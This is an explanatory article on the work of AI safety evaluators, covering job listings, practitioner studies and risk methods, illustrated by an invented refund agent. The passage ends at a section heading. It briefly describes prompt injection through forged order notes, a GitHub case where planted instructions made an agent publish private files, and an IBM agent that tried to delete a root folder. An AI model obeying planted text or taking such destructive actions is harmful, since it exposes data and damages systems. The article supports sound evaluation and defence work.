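# The work of a safety evaluator inside an AI company: finding risks, designing evaluations and getting findings acted on

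## What the job is and where it sits in the company

A safety evaluator at an artificial intelligence (AI) company looks for ways the company's models or products could cause harm, tests for those harms, and reports the results to colleagues who can change the product. A model is the trained system that produces text, code or actions. A product is what customers use, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool, or an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build large models and sell access to them, hire for this work. So do Google and Microsoft, which also add AI to products that are much older than the models. Employers rarely use the title "safety evaluator" and instead advertise for analysts, research engineers, red team engineers, threat modelers and data scientists.

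Government institutes, non-profit organisations and contractors run similar tests from outside the company. They test whatever the developer gives them access to, and they report the results to the developer, a government or the public. An employee can usually test unfinished versions, read the instructions that engineers wrote for the product, and talk to the person who could change them. But the employee is also paid by the company that wants to launch the product, which can create a conflict of interest.

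Safety researchers also do work closely related to the evaluator's. Anthropic hires people for its Alignment Science team to do "exploratory experimental research", with a focus on risks from powerful future systems. These researchers produce papers and blog posts, and a puzzling result can still be a good one. An evaluator has to answer a narrower question, whether this version of a product is fit for release, by a date someone else chose. Some jobs combine research and evaluation. For example, Anthropic has advertised for an engineer who runs experiments on how to evaluate models better, then builds the successful methods into tests that run during training and at launch.

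Companies built the role from existing work in responsible AI, trust and safety, and security. Responsible AI is the effort to find and reduce unfair or otherwise harmful effects of AI systems on people. *Designing Responsible AI* (Wang, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with practitioners at a large technology company. Some were responsible-AI experts whose formal job was to evaluate projects and give advice, and others were designers who did similar work informally while they built prototypes. Later that year, Meier-Hellstern wrote from inside a responsible-AI team about adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023). Trust-and-safety departments enforce a platform's rules against abuse and fraud. Google set up its Content Adversarial Red Team in that part of the company and called it "a new team" in an early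 advertisement. Security staff contributed red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to discover failures rather than count them.

The mixture still shows in what employers ask of applicants. Anthropic wants applicants for *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* to have experience in trust and safety, content operations or policy enforcement. For *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), it wants experience in red teaming, application security or penetration testing (authorised attacks on computer systems), and a public body of work such as disclosed vulnerabilities. Yet it lists the red team post under a department named "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

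### Models, products and the terms of a test

The refund agent is an invented example to illustrate the basic terms. It is an AI customer-support agent for an online shop, and it can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200.

A model evaluation tests the model alone or in a standard test set-up. An evaluator might send the model behind the refund agent a few hundred messages asking for refunds on other people's orders, and count how often it agrees. A product evaluation tests the whole product: the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the people who use it. The evaluator might open an account in a test copy of the shop, ask the agent to refund a stranger's order, and check the payment record to see whether money moved.

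Results from testing the model alone and testing the whole product can differ in either direction. The model may agree to a refund that the payment system then rejects because the names do not match. Or the model may refuse every such request in the standard set-up, then pay a refund in the shop because its look-up tool returned a forged note saying the customer was owed the money.

Three more words describe the parts of a test:

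- The construct is the property that the test is meant to measure. For the refund agent it could be "pays refunds only to the account holder".
- The metric is the number that the test produces, such as the share of unauthorised requests that the agent paid.
- The criterion is the value of the metric that counts as acceptable. "None" would be a criterion, and so would "one in a thousand", provided that someone wrote it down before the test ran.

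Keeping the construct, the metric and the criterion separate prevents some common mistakes. If the construct is about payments, counting polite refusals doesn't measure it, because an agent can apologise and pay in the same turn. And if a team decides that a number is good enough only after seeing it, the team had no criterion to judge it by.

### Three kinds of post

Some evaluators test for capabilities that could cause severe harm. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into protected computer systems, or escape its operators' control. At OpenAI the Preparedness team does this work. In the job listing *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), OpenAI is seeking someone to "own the scientific validity" of these tests. The researcher designs them from threat models, which are detailed accounts of who might use a system to do damage, what damage they might do,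 and how. The researcher also assembles the test cases, defines the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a case passed or failed) and gives guidance on thresholds. The results go into capability reports and the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Older tests also need maintenance so that they don't become outdated without anyone noticing.

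Colleagues on the same team do related work before and after the testing. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* writes the threat models and works with technical staff to make sure that the tests cover the severe risks. The *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, whose job OpenAI describes as going beyond "running evals" (evaluations), works on the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, measuring both the harm they miss and the legitimate use they obstruct. The *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* helps to build safeguards against cyber misuse across the company's products and also attacks them, so the same employee can be both builder and tester.

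The nearest counterpart at Anthropic is the *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, advertised in 2025, in the period of the Claude 4 models. RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling increasingly capable models. The engineers automate tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold in autonomous replication, cybersecurity, or biological and chemical research. One sample project is to connect Claude, Anthropic's model, to new tools to get its best performance in a given domain. Another is to cut the time an evaluation takes from days to minutes. Anthropic doesn't require previous AI research experience or expertise in the risk areas, which colleagues and outside specialists provide.

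Testing is only one part of a newer job in this branch, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. People in this role build autonomous AI systems to stand in for hostile ones, then build defensive agents to counter them. They turn the findings into demonstrations for policymakers and the public, so much of their audience is outside the company.

Other evaluators test against the usage policy, the company's rules on what people may do with its models. Anthropic's Safeguards team has several such jobs. The Safety Evaluations analyst checks models against safety and policy standards before and after launch. Anthropic also wants an engineer to work on evaluation methods, checking whether the test cases resemble real use and whether the graders are accurate. That work covers misuse, user well-being and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that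 the model reads. The red team engineer attacks the products themselves. Anthropic mentions account manipulation, payment fraud and attackers who chain several weaknesses together, which is close to what the refund agent would face. Most of these harms are less severe than a biological weapon but far more likely to occur.

In companies with a wide range of products, the evaluator often serves many product groups in turn. Microsoft's *Security Researcher* joins an AI Red Team that tests the highest-risk models and products in short sprints before launch and coaches developers on mitigations, the changes that lower a risk. Microsoft's *Security Researcher II* lists the product groups as "priority recipients and collaborators". Google's *Senior Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* describes deliberately unstructured testing to find content risks that the structured evaluations missed. Google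 expects the team to work with product, engineering and research staff to put fixes in place, and warns applicants that they may see graphic or upsetting material. Google was still recruiting for the team in August 2026, with *Senior Engineering Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026).

The amount of programming varies widely between jobs. Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training* builds automated safety tests and also develops training methods that make models safer. Microsoft grades its *Responsible AI Assessment Lead* as technical programme management, and the qualifications include four years of managing projects across teams and one year of reading or writing code. At Anthropic, the engineering job also pays more. The red team engineer earns $320,000 to $405,000 a year, and the Safety Evaluations analyst earns $230,000 to $270,000.

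### The duties in one advertisement

Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for a Safety Evaluations analyst gives the fullest list of duties, seven in all, for someone whose main job is evaluation.

The analyst supports launches by running the evaluations on a new model, interpreting the results, and telling the right people about regressions, which are behaviours that were acceptable in an earlier version but have become worse. If the shop using the refund agent moved to a newer model, the analyst would want to know whether it grants refunds more readily than the old one, even if both models pass the evaluations.

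Long before a launch, the analyst works with policy and domain experts to identify risks and choose a way to test for each. The analyst relies on them for knowledge of the rules and of subjects such as fraud or self-harm, and advises them on what a test can establish. They keep working together after the test is built, because policies change, attackers change their methods, and models gain abilities that the first version of the test was not designed to cover.

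When a result is bad, the analyst's job is to interpret it with the teams concerned and to "drive" mitigations, as Anthropic puts it. This means coordinating the work, since someone else usually retrains the model, rewrites the instructions or adds the safeguard. So the company looks for people with "strong program management instincts" who track timelines and dependencies.

The evaluator also has to keep the evaluations "unsaturated, high-signal, and insightful" as models improve. A test is saturated when every new model scores close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. A set of crude refund requests would saturate quickly, and the evaluator would then have to write harder cases, which takes time that doesn't appear in a launch schedule.

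Anthropic also wants the analyst to develop processes for product-specific evaluations as its range of products grows. A general test of whether a model assists fraud is of little use to a team whose agent can move money, and writing each new test from scratch would not scale. For the same reason, the analyst helps to plan tools that let non-technical colleagues create and revise tests on their own. The methods engineer in the neighbouring advertisement would build such tools for policy experts, so Anthropic seems to be using the two posts to let people who understand a harm write the tests for it.

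The remaining duty is to document how the team creates, runs and interprets evaluations. A colleague who reads "2% failed" six months later needs to know which version the team tested, with what instructions, and what counted as a failure.

Only the launch work is mainly running tests. Most of the rest is deciding what to test, getting others to act, and building the systems for the next round. Anthropic asks for a generalist who can make judgement calls with incomplete information and who knows databases and spreadsheets well enough to maintain workflows. It does not ask for a background in machine-learning research.

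A job advertisement is much better evidence of what an employer wants than of how people in the job spend their days, and sometimes even the description of what the employer wants is careless. Anthropic's *Enforcement Operations Lead* job involves managing outside content reviewers, regulatory reporting and copyright, but the advertisement's opening paragraphs describe the Safety Evaluations analyst and use that job title. Someone seems to have copied them from the analyst's advertisement.

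### How product teams spend their effort

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied teams at Microsoft that were adding large language models, the kind behind chat assistants, to products. They interviewed 26 managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. They received 332 responses, under 3%, and only 182 of the respondents went to the part about language models. The participants built AI features and tested their general quality. Few if any were full-time safety evaluators, so the study mostly describes the people whose work an evaluator would assess.

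In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported spending manual effort on evaluation, and one interviewee doubted that full automation was possible because the process "requires us to keep our brain on". Only 29.6% had automated their tests to run on a schedule. Using a language model to grade outputs should save labour, and 50.6% did so, but 65.6% found such evaluations unreliable, often needing several attempts to tell a real problem from a fluke. Teams that used model graders therefore tended to have people check the grades.

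Much of the effort goes into deciding what to measure. One interviewee said teams had "gotten into so many arguments" over what counts as a bug, and 46.5% of respondents agreed that people choose metrics ad hoc. This is the problem of constructs and criteria again. One interviewee described engineers who treat an evaluation as a unit test, a small automatic check of code that must pass every time. That interviewee thought 63 failures on a benchmark could be perfectly acceptable, since they showed where the system's limits were.

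Nahar and colleagues also found a gap between model and product evaluation. One engineer said there were many good tools for testing a single call to a model, but not for testing systems in which another program acts on the model's answer and feeds the result back in. Microsoft's infrastructure staff had to build their own framework for testing the whole system, and 38.2% of respondents had adopted automated tests of that kind.

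Among the respondents, 55.9% reported safety evaluations and 48% reported red teaming, but every feature that used a language model needed approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before release. Teams had to return to the board after each significant change. One engineer said that changing the model meant rerunning all the offline evaluations, red-teaming the feature, getting the board's approval, and only then trying the new version on some of the users. Much of the work is therefore repetition, and the amount depends on how often the underlying model changes.

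These figures are shares of people, and the study did not measure hours. They come from volunteers at one company and are becoming dated. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, describes interview research on AI-based software as predating the shift to agents, and the Microsoft fieldwork is from that earlier period. Agents probably add to the work, because an agent that can pay refunds has more ways to fail than a feature that drafts slides. They may also take over some of it, since Anthropic now wants its analyst to adopt AI-assisted workflows. The Microsoft study cannot show which effect is larger.

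### The teams around the evaluator

Evaluators alone can fix hardly any of the problems they find, and other teams hold most of the information that a good test needs. The employers' job descriptions each cover part of this exchange. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, staff study real incidents and turn them into repeatable tests and material for training. The team behind OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* wants reliable evaluations while training is still under way. A product manager for safeguards at Anthropic sets out business and technical trade-offs and writes the requirements for a minimal and an ideal version. An enforcement analyst at Anthropic builds procedures for catching attempts to manipulate elections or track individuals, and so learns what misuse looks like outside a test. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* reports to senior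 leadership on prevalence, meaning how often harm occurs in real use.

The following table lists such exchanges, with gaps filled by inference, especially for legal staff, whom the employers mention only in passing.

| Team | What it supplies to the evaluator | What it needs back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New model versions in time to test them, and an account of what changed | Many examples of a failure and the pattern behind them, in a form that can go into training |
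| Product engineering | A test copy of the product with its real instructions, tools and permissions | A failure that an engineer can reproduce, and a test to rerun after the fix |
| Product management | The intended users, the planned features and the launch date | The seriousness of the problem, and what each mitigation would cost users, including false refusals (legitimate requests that the system turns down) |
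| Policy | The rules, with examples of what they allow and forbid | Cases in which the product breaks a rule, or in which the rule gives no clear answer |
| Legal | Duties towards regulators and customers, and limits on the use of personal data | An accurate record of what the company tested, found and changed |
| Enforcement | Patterns of real misuse and reports from users | Early warning of abuse that a new model or feature makes easier |
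| Leadership | Staff, time, and a statement of how much risk the company accepts | A short account of the remaining risk, how certain it is, and the options |

Where evaluators sit in the organisation differs between companies. OpenAI puts Preparedness in its Safety Systems organisation. Anthropic puts the Frontier Red Team in Policy, while the Safeguards posts are in a trust-and-safety department, so evaluators at one company can report to different managers. Google's red team for content is part of Trust and Safety. An evaluator's position affects what they know, though it doesn't show how much influence they have relative to a product team. An interviewee told Nahar and colleagues that red teaming at Microsoft happened at more than one level: a higher-level team tested for security and some responsible-AI harms, while a "purple team" attached to the product attacked it using inside knowledge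 of how it worked. A central team sees mistakes that recur across products, while an attached team is more likely to know details of its own product, such as a forgotten second way for a refund agent to issue a payment.

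## Finding and ranking risks across product teams

Before testing a product, an evaluator has to learn what it can read, do and change, and list the people it could harm. The evaluator then writes each risk as a single statement, ranks the statements, and finds an owner for each. The list of risks usually has to change later, because engineers add a tool or an attack reveals a path to harm that nobody had written down.

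### What the product can reach

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team up to October 2024. Its first lesson is to start from a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because a team that starts from its favourite attacks is less likely to find failures that matter.

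The harm a product could cause depends partly on its model. A large model can often decode instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but a small model may not be able to, so testing the small one for encoded attacks would probably waste time. The harm depends even more on where the company uses the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records. The same model could run both, but a mistake in a patient summary could do far more damage.

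The refund agent has a short inventory. A customer opens a chat on the shop's website, with or without logging in. The agent can read any order if it has the order number, including the delivery address and any notes, some of which customers write on the returns form. It can pay a refund of up to $200, to the card that paid for the order or as store credit, which appears in the chat as a code that anyone can spend. It passes larger refunds to staff. For card refunds, the payment system checks that the name on the card matches the name on the order. Store credit has no such check because in the past only staff issued it, after confirming who the customer was.

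An evaluator would get most of this from the tool definitions and permissions, then check it in a test copy of the shop, since a design document may describe what engineers meant to build rather than what they built. Listing what the agent reads needs as much care as listing what it pays, because a stranger can put text in front of the model through a harmless-looking returns form.

### Who could be harmed, and how to write it down

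In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analyze a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. They identify the direct stakeholders, such as the user, and the indirect ones, such as the other people invited to a meeting. They then list what each person values and count a failure to protect it as a loss. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late message is a loss because the other attendees value timely notice. In their example, which involves no attack, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same hour as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

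The list of people the refund agent could harm should go beyond the shop and the account holder to include the honest customer it wrongly turns away, the support staff who deal with the complaints, and whoever lives at the delivery address. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a framework the company uses to prompt this kind of thinking, with five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy. The company calls it a structured lens rather than a formal grading system, and considers the likelihood and scale of misuse alongside it. A team building a payment tool would think of economic harm unprompted, but the word "physical" might lead it to ask whether the agent would read out an address to a customer's violent former partner.

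A written risk should state who is harmed, what happens, by what path, and past which permission. "Fraud" and "prompt injection" are topics, and a team can agree that they matter without agreeing on anything to do. Here is a risk:

> The shop allows refunds only to the account holder, but the agent refunds an account holder's order to a stranger who knows the order number, and the account holder loses the money they were owed.

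Naming the permission often starts the most useful argument, because the team may discover that it has no rule. For example, if a husband collects the refund on his wife's order, nobody can call the payment a failure until policy staff decide whether that is allowed.

Microsoft's red team uses a more detailed form for the same purpose. Each entry lists the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that made them work, and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into the failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user than when an attacker has worked to extract it. They add that most AI safety research assumes an attacker. An evaluator who made the same assumption would not have recorded the calendar agent's email.

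### Published lists and analysis from first principles

Published lists of AI risks are the easiest place to start. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use. They recommend lists because these expose blind spots and give managers and researchers a common vocabulary. They also advise keeping at least two, since any single list will probably miss something. Writing a list from scratch is slow work, and Google DeepMind's list of language-model risks had 23 authors.

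Published lists of risks don't keep up with new kinds of product. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the concerns of 35 developers at IBM with the AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue. It counted ten risks specific to agents, three of which the catalogue did not fully cover: agents that break their own written rules, errors that build up from step to step, and delays that do the same. Lists are also general by design. An entry such as "unauthorized use" would apply to the refund agent, but it would not lead anyone to the store-credit code.

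System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the particular product instead. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for complex engineered systems, and it is used mainly in fields such as aviation. The analyst defines the losses, meaning outcomes that nobody wants, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to them. The analyst then inverts each hazard into a constraint, so the hazard of an aircraft leaving the runway becomes the constraint that it must stay on the runway. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why that might happen. Koessler and Schuett give an aircraft braking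 example in which the crew fails to brake by hand when the automatic brake is not working properly, perhaps because wheel-speed signals briefly read zero.

Applied to the refund agent, the analysis would run like this:

- Loss: an account holder or the shop loses money.
- Hazard: the agent can order a payment while nobody has established who is asking.
- Constraint: no refund goes out until the shop's login system has confirmed that the person asking owns the account.
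- Unsafe actions: the agent pays without the check. It pays twice because the first confirmation arrived late. It checks at the start of a chat and pays half an hour later, when someone else is using the same computer. It withholds a refund that the customer is owed.
- Test: open a chat without logging in, ask for a refund on another person's order, and look for a payment.

The method is good at finding conflicts between features that are safe on their own. Doshi and colleagues, who adapted it to agents, derive two requirements for their calendar agent. Its emails must leave out private information unless the user permits it, and it must promptly notify every attendee of a change. An engineer could easily approve the notification feature, but requiring the agent to send notifications gives it an opportunity to leak private information. The researchers' evidence for the method is preliminary.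 They turned the requirements into rules about which data could go to which tools, then checked a formal model of the system and found that leaks were possible without the rules but not with them. They had not yet built the rules into a working agent framework.

STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to products built on machine learning, also describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that it may just find different ones, so it is uncertain whether the extra work is worthwhile. They suggest starting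 with a bow-tie and keeping STPA for complicated problems.

### The refund agent in a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event at its centre. Its causes fan out to the left, and between each cause and the event the team writes preventive controls that should stop one from leading to the other. The consequences fan out to the right, with protective controls that limit the damage if the event happens. The event can be small or very large. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the example of a human losing control of a powerful agent, with red teaming among the preventive controls and an international shutdown protocol among the protective ones.

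For the refund agent, the central event is a refund paid to someone who does not own the account. The table lists the diagram's contents, starting with the causes.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A stranger gives a real order number without logging in | Require a login before any refund |
| Cause | A logged-in customer asks for a refund on someone else's order | Have the payment system compare the order with the logged-in account |
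| Cause | A note typed into the returns form claims that staff have approved the refund | Accept approvals only from the staff system, never from text in an order |
| Cause | The agent pays in store credit, which skips the name check | Apply the same ownership check to both kinds of refund |
| Consequence | The account holder doesn't get the money | Email the account holder about every refund, and repay losses |
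| Consequence | The stranger spends the credit before anyone notices | Hold new credit for a day before anyone can spend it |
| Consequence | The stranger repeats the trick on many orders | Limit refunds per device, and alert fraud staff |

Drawing this diagram takes an afternoon and can change people's plans. A team worried about forged notes might have planned to write sterner instructions for the model. The diagram shows four ways to reach the same event, and an ownership check in the payment system would block most of them, even if the model acted on false information. The diagram also shows gaps, because a cause with no control has an empty cell beside it.

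The diagram is bad at showing how one line affects another. The one-day hold is useful only if the account holder reads the email within the day, so a fault in the email system would weaken two protective controls at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) contrasts bow-ties, which assess controls against a single event, with STPA, which also treats interactions between components as possible causes. Controls can even combine to cause the harm. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) models the Facebook outage of October 2021, in which safety and security barriers interacted to take the service down.

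Koessler and Schuett also caution that a bow-tie diagram often only records what people already know. They warn that some diagrams need protection, because a map of every control and its weak points would help an attacker.

### Attackers, experts, users and past incidents

Red teaming can find attack paths that nobody anticipated during planning. In one case, Microsoft's red team examined an AI application for processing video and found a weakness in an ordinary, outdated piece of video software. An attacker could use a specially made file to get the service to reach internal resources that were off limits to outsiders. The application's owners updated the software and cut it off from the network. Because the flaw was outside the model, testing only the model's behaviour would have missed it.

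The same team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones and that real attackers prefer them, so an evaluator shouldn't discount a risk because the method looks crude. Red teaming can also uncover kinds of harm that no standard test measures yet. When the team suspected that newer models might be persuasive enough to run scams, it connected one to speech software and showed that the combination could hold a fraudulent conversation by voice. Red teaming takes a lot of skilled human effort, and it shows that a failure can occur but not how often users would meet it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe their own team's work through five cases they chose, and those cases don't show what the team overlooked.

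Outside experts know things about harm that engineers and attackers don't. In what Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing, specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern, and the company then tests its policies by giving its models difficult prompts. During the 2024 United States election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to understand when Claude might give outdated information. As a result, it added a banner directing people looking for voting information to authoritative sources. Microsoft has consulted experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how a chatbot should treat a user in distress.

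For the refund agent, a fraud investigator would be more useful than another machine-learning researcher. But outside experts may not know the product well. A fraud investigator who sees only sample conversations has no reason to ask about store credit, and the company may hesitate to show outsiders how its payment controls work. The company also picks the experts, so it tends to hear about risks it already suspects.

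Users notice harms that affect their own lives. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found stereotypes, such as that disabled people are mostly sad and use wheelchairs. In the researchers' own early study, 11 people tested an image generator for bias. They found more when they drew on places they had lived or jobs they knew, although most didn't think to do this until the researchers suggested it. Industry practitioners have trouble turning such reports into changes, so the researchers built a tool that lets users compare outputs, discuss them and file structured reports. They tried it with 45 users over three weeks, and the practitioners who looked at the results found them usable.

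That study covered only image generators, where the person looking at the output can see the problem. With the refund agent, an account holder whose money went to a stranger never saw the chat. They would complain about a missing refund, probably to another department, and staff might not connect the complaint with the agent.

Past incidents, including those at other companies, are better evidence than speculation. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents. The refund agent's team can also learn from support staff, who have spent years listening to callers who want other people's refunds. After launch, monitoring real use can reveal more incidents. But incident records only cover what has already happened and been noticed, and a new product may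 have none. Anthropic tested its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, before launch and found that it could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods before releasing the tool, and made it possible to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

### What developers notice and leave out

Developers often judge their product's risks without an evaluator present. The 35 IBM developers in Lee and colleagues' study came from different product teams, all building agents that people use directly. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each. Before the interview, each developer received a list of eight principles, including privacy, fairness and accountability. They chose the three that worried them most for their product and marked which of the related risks were relevant. The researchers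 picked five of these relevant risks at random. The developer ranked the five and explained the order, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had already tried to reduce.

The developers noticed the risks that would stop their product from working. Nineteen of the 35 talked about inaccuracy, which gets worse when an agent takes many steps without supervision, and 16 talked about actions that nobody could explain or trace. Fourteen mentioned leaks of personal or company information, and 10 mentioned attacks or damage through connected tools. The cybersecurity team had noticed one developer's agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which would have wrecked the machine it was running on.

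Lee and colleagues think the developers' main blind spots were job losses and privacy, which rank among the public's top concerns in a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. The claim about privacy needs qualifying, because 14 developers did discuss leaks, but they seem not to have considered how much of a person's data an agent needs in order to act for them at all. The design of the exercise may partly explain why developers overlooked job losses. They could place a risk on the ranking board only if it fell under one of the three principles they had chosen, so anyone who hadn't chosen the principle about human and social wellbeing never had to decide where job losses belonged.

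When explaining their rankings, 14 developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures in live use, 11 the law, and 9 the priorities of the business or its clients. None of these reasons clearly covers harm the agent might do to people who don't use the product, unless that harm leads to a lost customer or a fine. The developers also ranked risks lower when they trusted the components involved. One had stopped worrying about invented tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", a claim an evaluator should test.

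Teams did not always deal with the risks they ranked highly. In 22 of the 35 interviews, developers said that mitigation added engineering work, because each control makes the system more complicated and someone has to maintain it as attacks change. Twelve said that controls made the agent less capable, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described limited ownership, either because another team had built the component or because they didn't see the risk as part of their job. One called himself "the tech guy" and left regulation to the organisation.

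These numbers count people who raised a subject in an interview of about an hour. A developer who didn't mention engineering cost may still have faced it, so "22 of 35" is not an estimate of how many teams have the problem. Self-reports can't show what the teams did, whether their controls worked, or whether anyone was harmed. IBM is also just one company, with its own AI ethics board and governance tools. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of agents. They were probably more alert to those risks than most developers, so the blind spots could well be larger elsewhere.

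### Ranking the list

An evaluator can rank risks by how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone could undo it, and how many people it would affect. These are rough judgements for four of the refund agent's risks:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Reversibility | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a stranger the refund on another person's order | Up to $200 per order | High once fraudsters hear of it | Partial: the shop can repay the customer, but can't recover spent credit | Potentially thousands of account holders |
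| The agent reads out a delivery address to a violent former partner | Injury or death | Low | None | One household at a time |
| The agent refuses a refund that the customer is owed | Up to $200 and a wasted afternoon | High | Good, if the customer can reach a person | Many customers |
| The agent pays the same refund twice | Up to $200 | Moderate | Good for card payments | Mainly the shop |

The next step is usually to score each risk's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and place it in a grid called a risk matrix. Some teams multiply the two scores, which is a problem because the scores only give an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

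Suppose each step on the severity scale means ten times the loss, so 2 means $1,000 and 5 means $1 million. On the likelihood scale, suppose 1 means a 1% chance in a year and 3 means a 50% chance. If we multiply severity by likelihood, a risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, and a risk with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. The second risk ranks higher, although its expected loss is $500 a year and the first risk's is $10,000.

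This example is unfavourable to the matrix but plausible. The method does worst when severe harms are rare and minor ones are common, which is often the case. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits the risk analyst Anthony Cox with showing that matrices can be worse than random choice. They remain popular because they are simple and their colours are easy to understand.

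The wording of a risk can also change its ranking. Koessler and Schuett point out that describing risks in more detail produces more of them, each with a lower rating. If the refund team split its first risk into separate entries for guessed order numbers, forged notes and store credit, each would look less likely than the whole, and all of them might fall below the threshold for action, even if no one intended it. Comparing risks described at a similar level of detail helps prevent this.

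Koessler and Schuett still recommend risk matrices, mainly for catastrophic risks, and suggest ways to make them safer. A company can give more weight to consequences than to likelihood. If likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, it can instead rate vulnerability, meaning how good the existing controls are. Rating vulnerability may be more honest for a product that hasn't launched, since the refund team can inspect its controls today but has no data on how many people will attempt fraud. It would also be sensible to keep all four columns visible, with a sentence of reasoning in each, and to require the team to deal with any severe and irreversible harm, however unlikely.

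Under such a rule the delivery address comes first. It is also easy to fix. The agent doesn't need the address to pay a refund, so the engineers can remove it from what the look-up tool returns. The stranger's refund then goes to the top of the list, and it has no similarly easy fix because the shop built the agent to pay refunds.

### Owners, and the risks between teams

Each risk on the list needs one named owner with the authority to change the affected component. That person is usually not the evaluator. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and budget to reduce them. Ownership becomes difficult when a product uses parts from several teams. One developer in Lee and colleagues' study relied on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The team that built the tool did not consider the vulnerability a priority, so the developer's team had to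 look for workarounds. Another developer worked on a system of several agents from different teams and found it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed.

The refund agent has this problem with store credit. The agent team built the chat and assumes that the payment system checks who gets the money, which is true for cards. The payments team built store credit for human staff and assumes that whoever issues it has already confirmed the customer's identity. Both components work as intended, so if each team reviewed only its own part, both could pass and the stranger would still get paid. The evaluator can find this kind of risk by following a single action from start to finish and asking each team what it expects the others to have checked.

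A shared risk register makes those expectations visible. It lists known risks with their ratings, controls, owners and review dates. Koessler and Schuett mention registers only in passing, as a traditional tool, and leave open how AI companies should record their assessments. It is important that the shop's teams share the register, because a payments engineer who plans to change the name check should be able to see that a chat product depends on it.

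The register stays current only if product teams report what they are building. A short intake form could ask for this whenever a team plans an AI feature or gives an existing one a new tool:

- What can it read, and who can write the text that it reads?
- What can it change or pay for, and which of those actions can nobody undo?
- Which other teams' components does it use, and what does it expect them to check?
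- What could go wrong that these questions have missed?

Employees who find a checklist burdensome may ignore it or fill it in superficially, and a checklist tends to miss whatever its writers didn't foresee. The open question at the end helps a little, though answering it takes more knowledge.

A liaison inside the product team can catch what the form misses. The liaison, perhaps an engineer, spends part of the week on safety and tells the evaluator when plans change. Microsoft's "purple team" also benefited from inside knowledge. A liaison with no time set aside for the work will probably drop it when a launch gets close. There is little evidence that any of these arrangements work at AI companies. Lee and colleagues document the problem of ownership across teams but did not test a remedy.

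The shop's register lists the payments team's engineering lead as the owner of the entry for the stranger's refund, because only that team can make store credit go through the same ownership check as a card refund. The agent team still has to require logins and stop the model from treating customers' notes as staff approvals. It reports that work to the owner, who can't close the entry until every path in the bow-tie diagram is closed.

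## Turning a risk into a test

The shop's risk register has an entry for refunds paid to strangers. To find out whether the agent still makes such payments, an evaluator must choose a construct, a set of test cases, the conditions, a grader, a metric and a criterion. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product, so the evaluator first needs to know what decision the result will inform.

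### Starting from the decision

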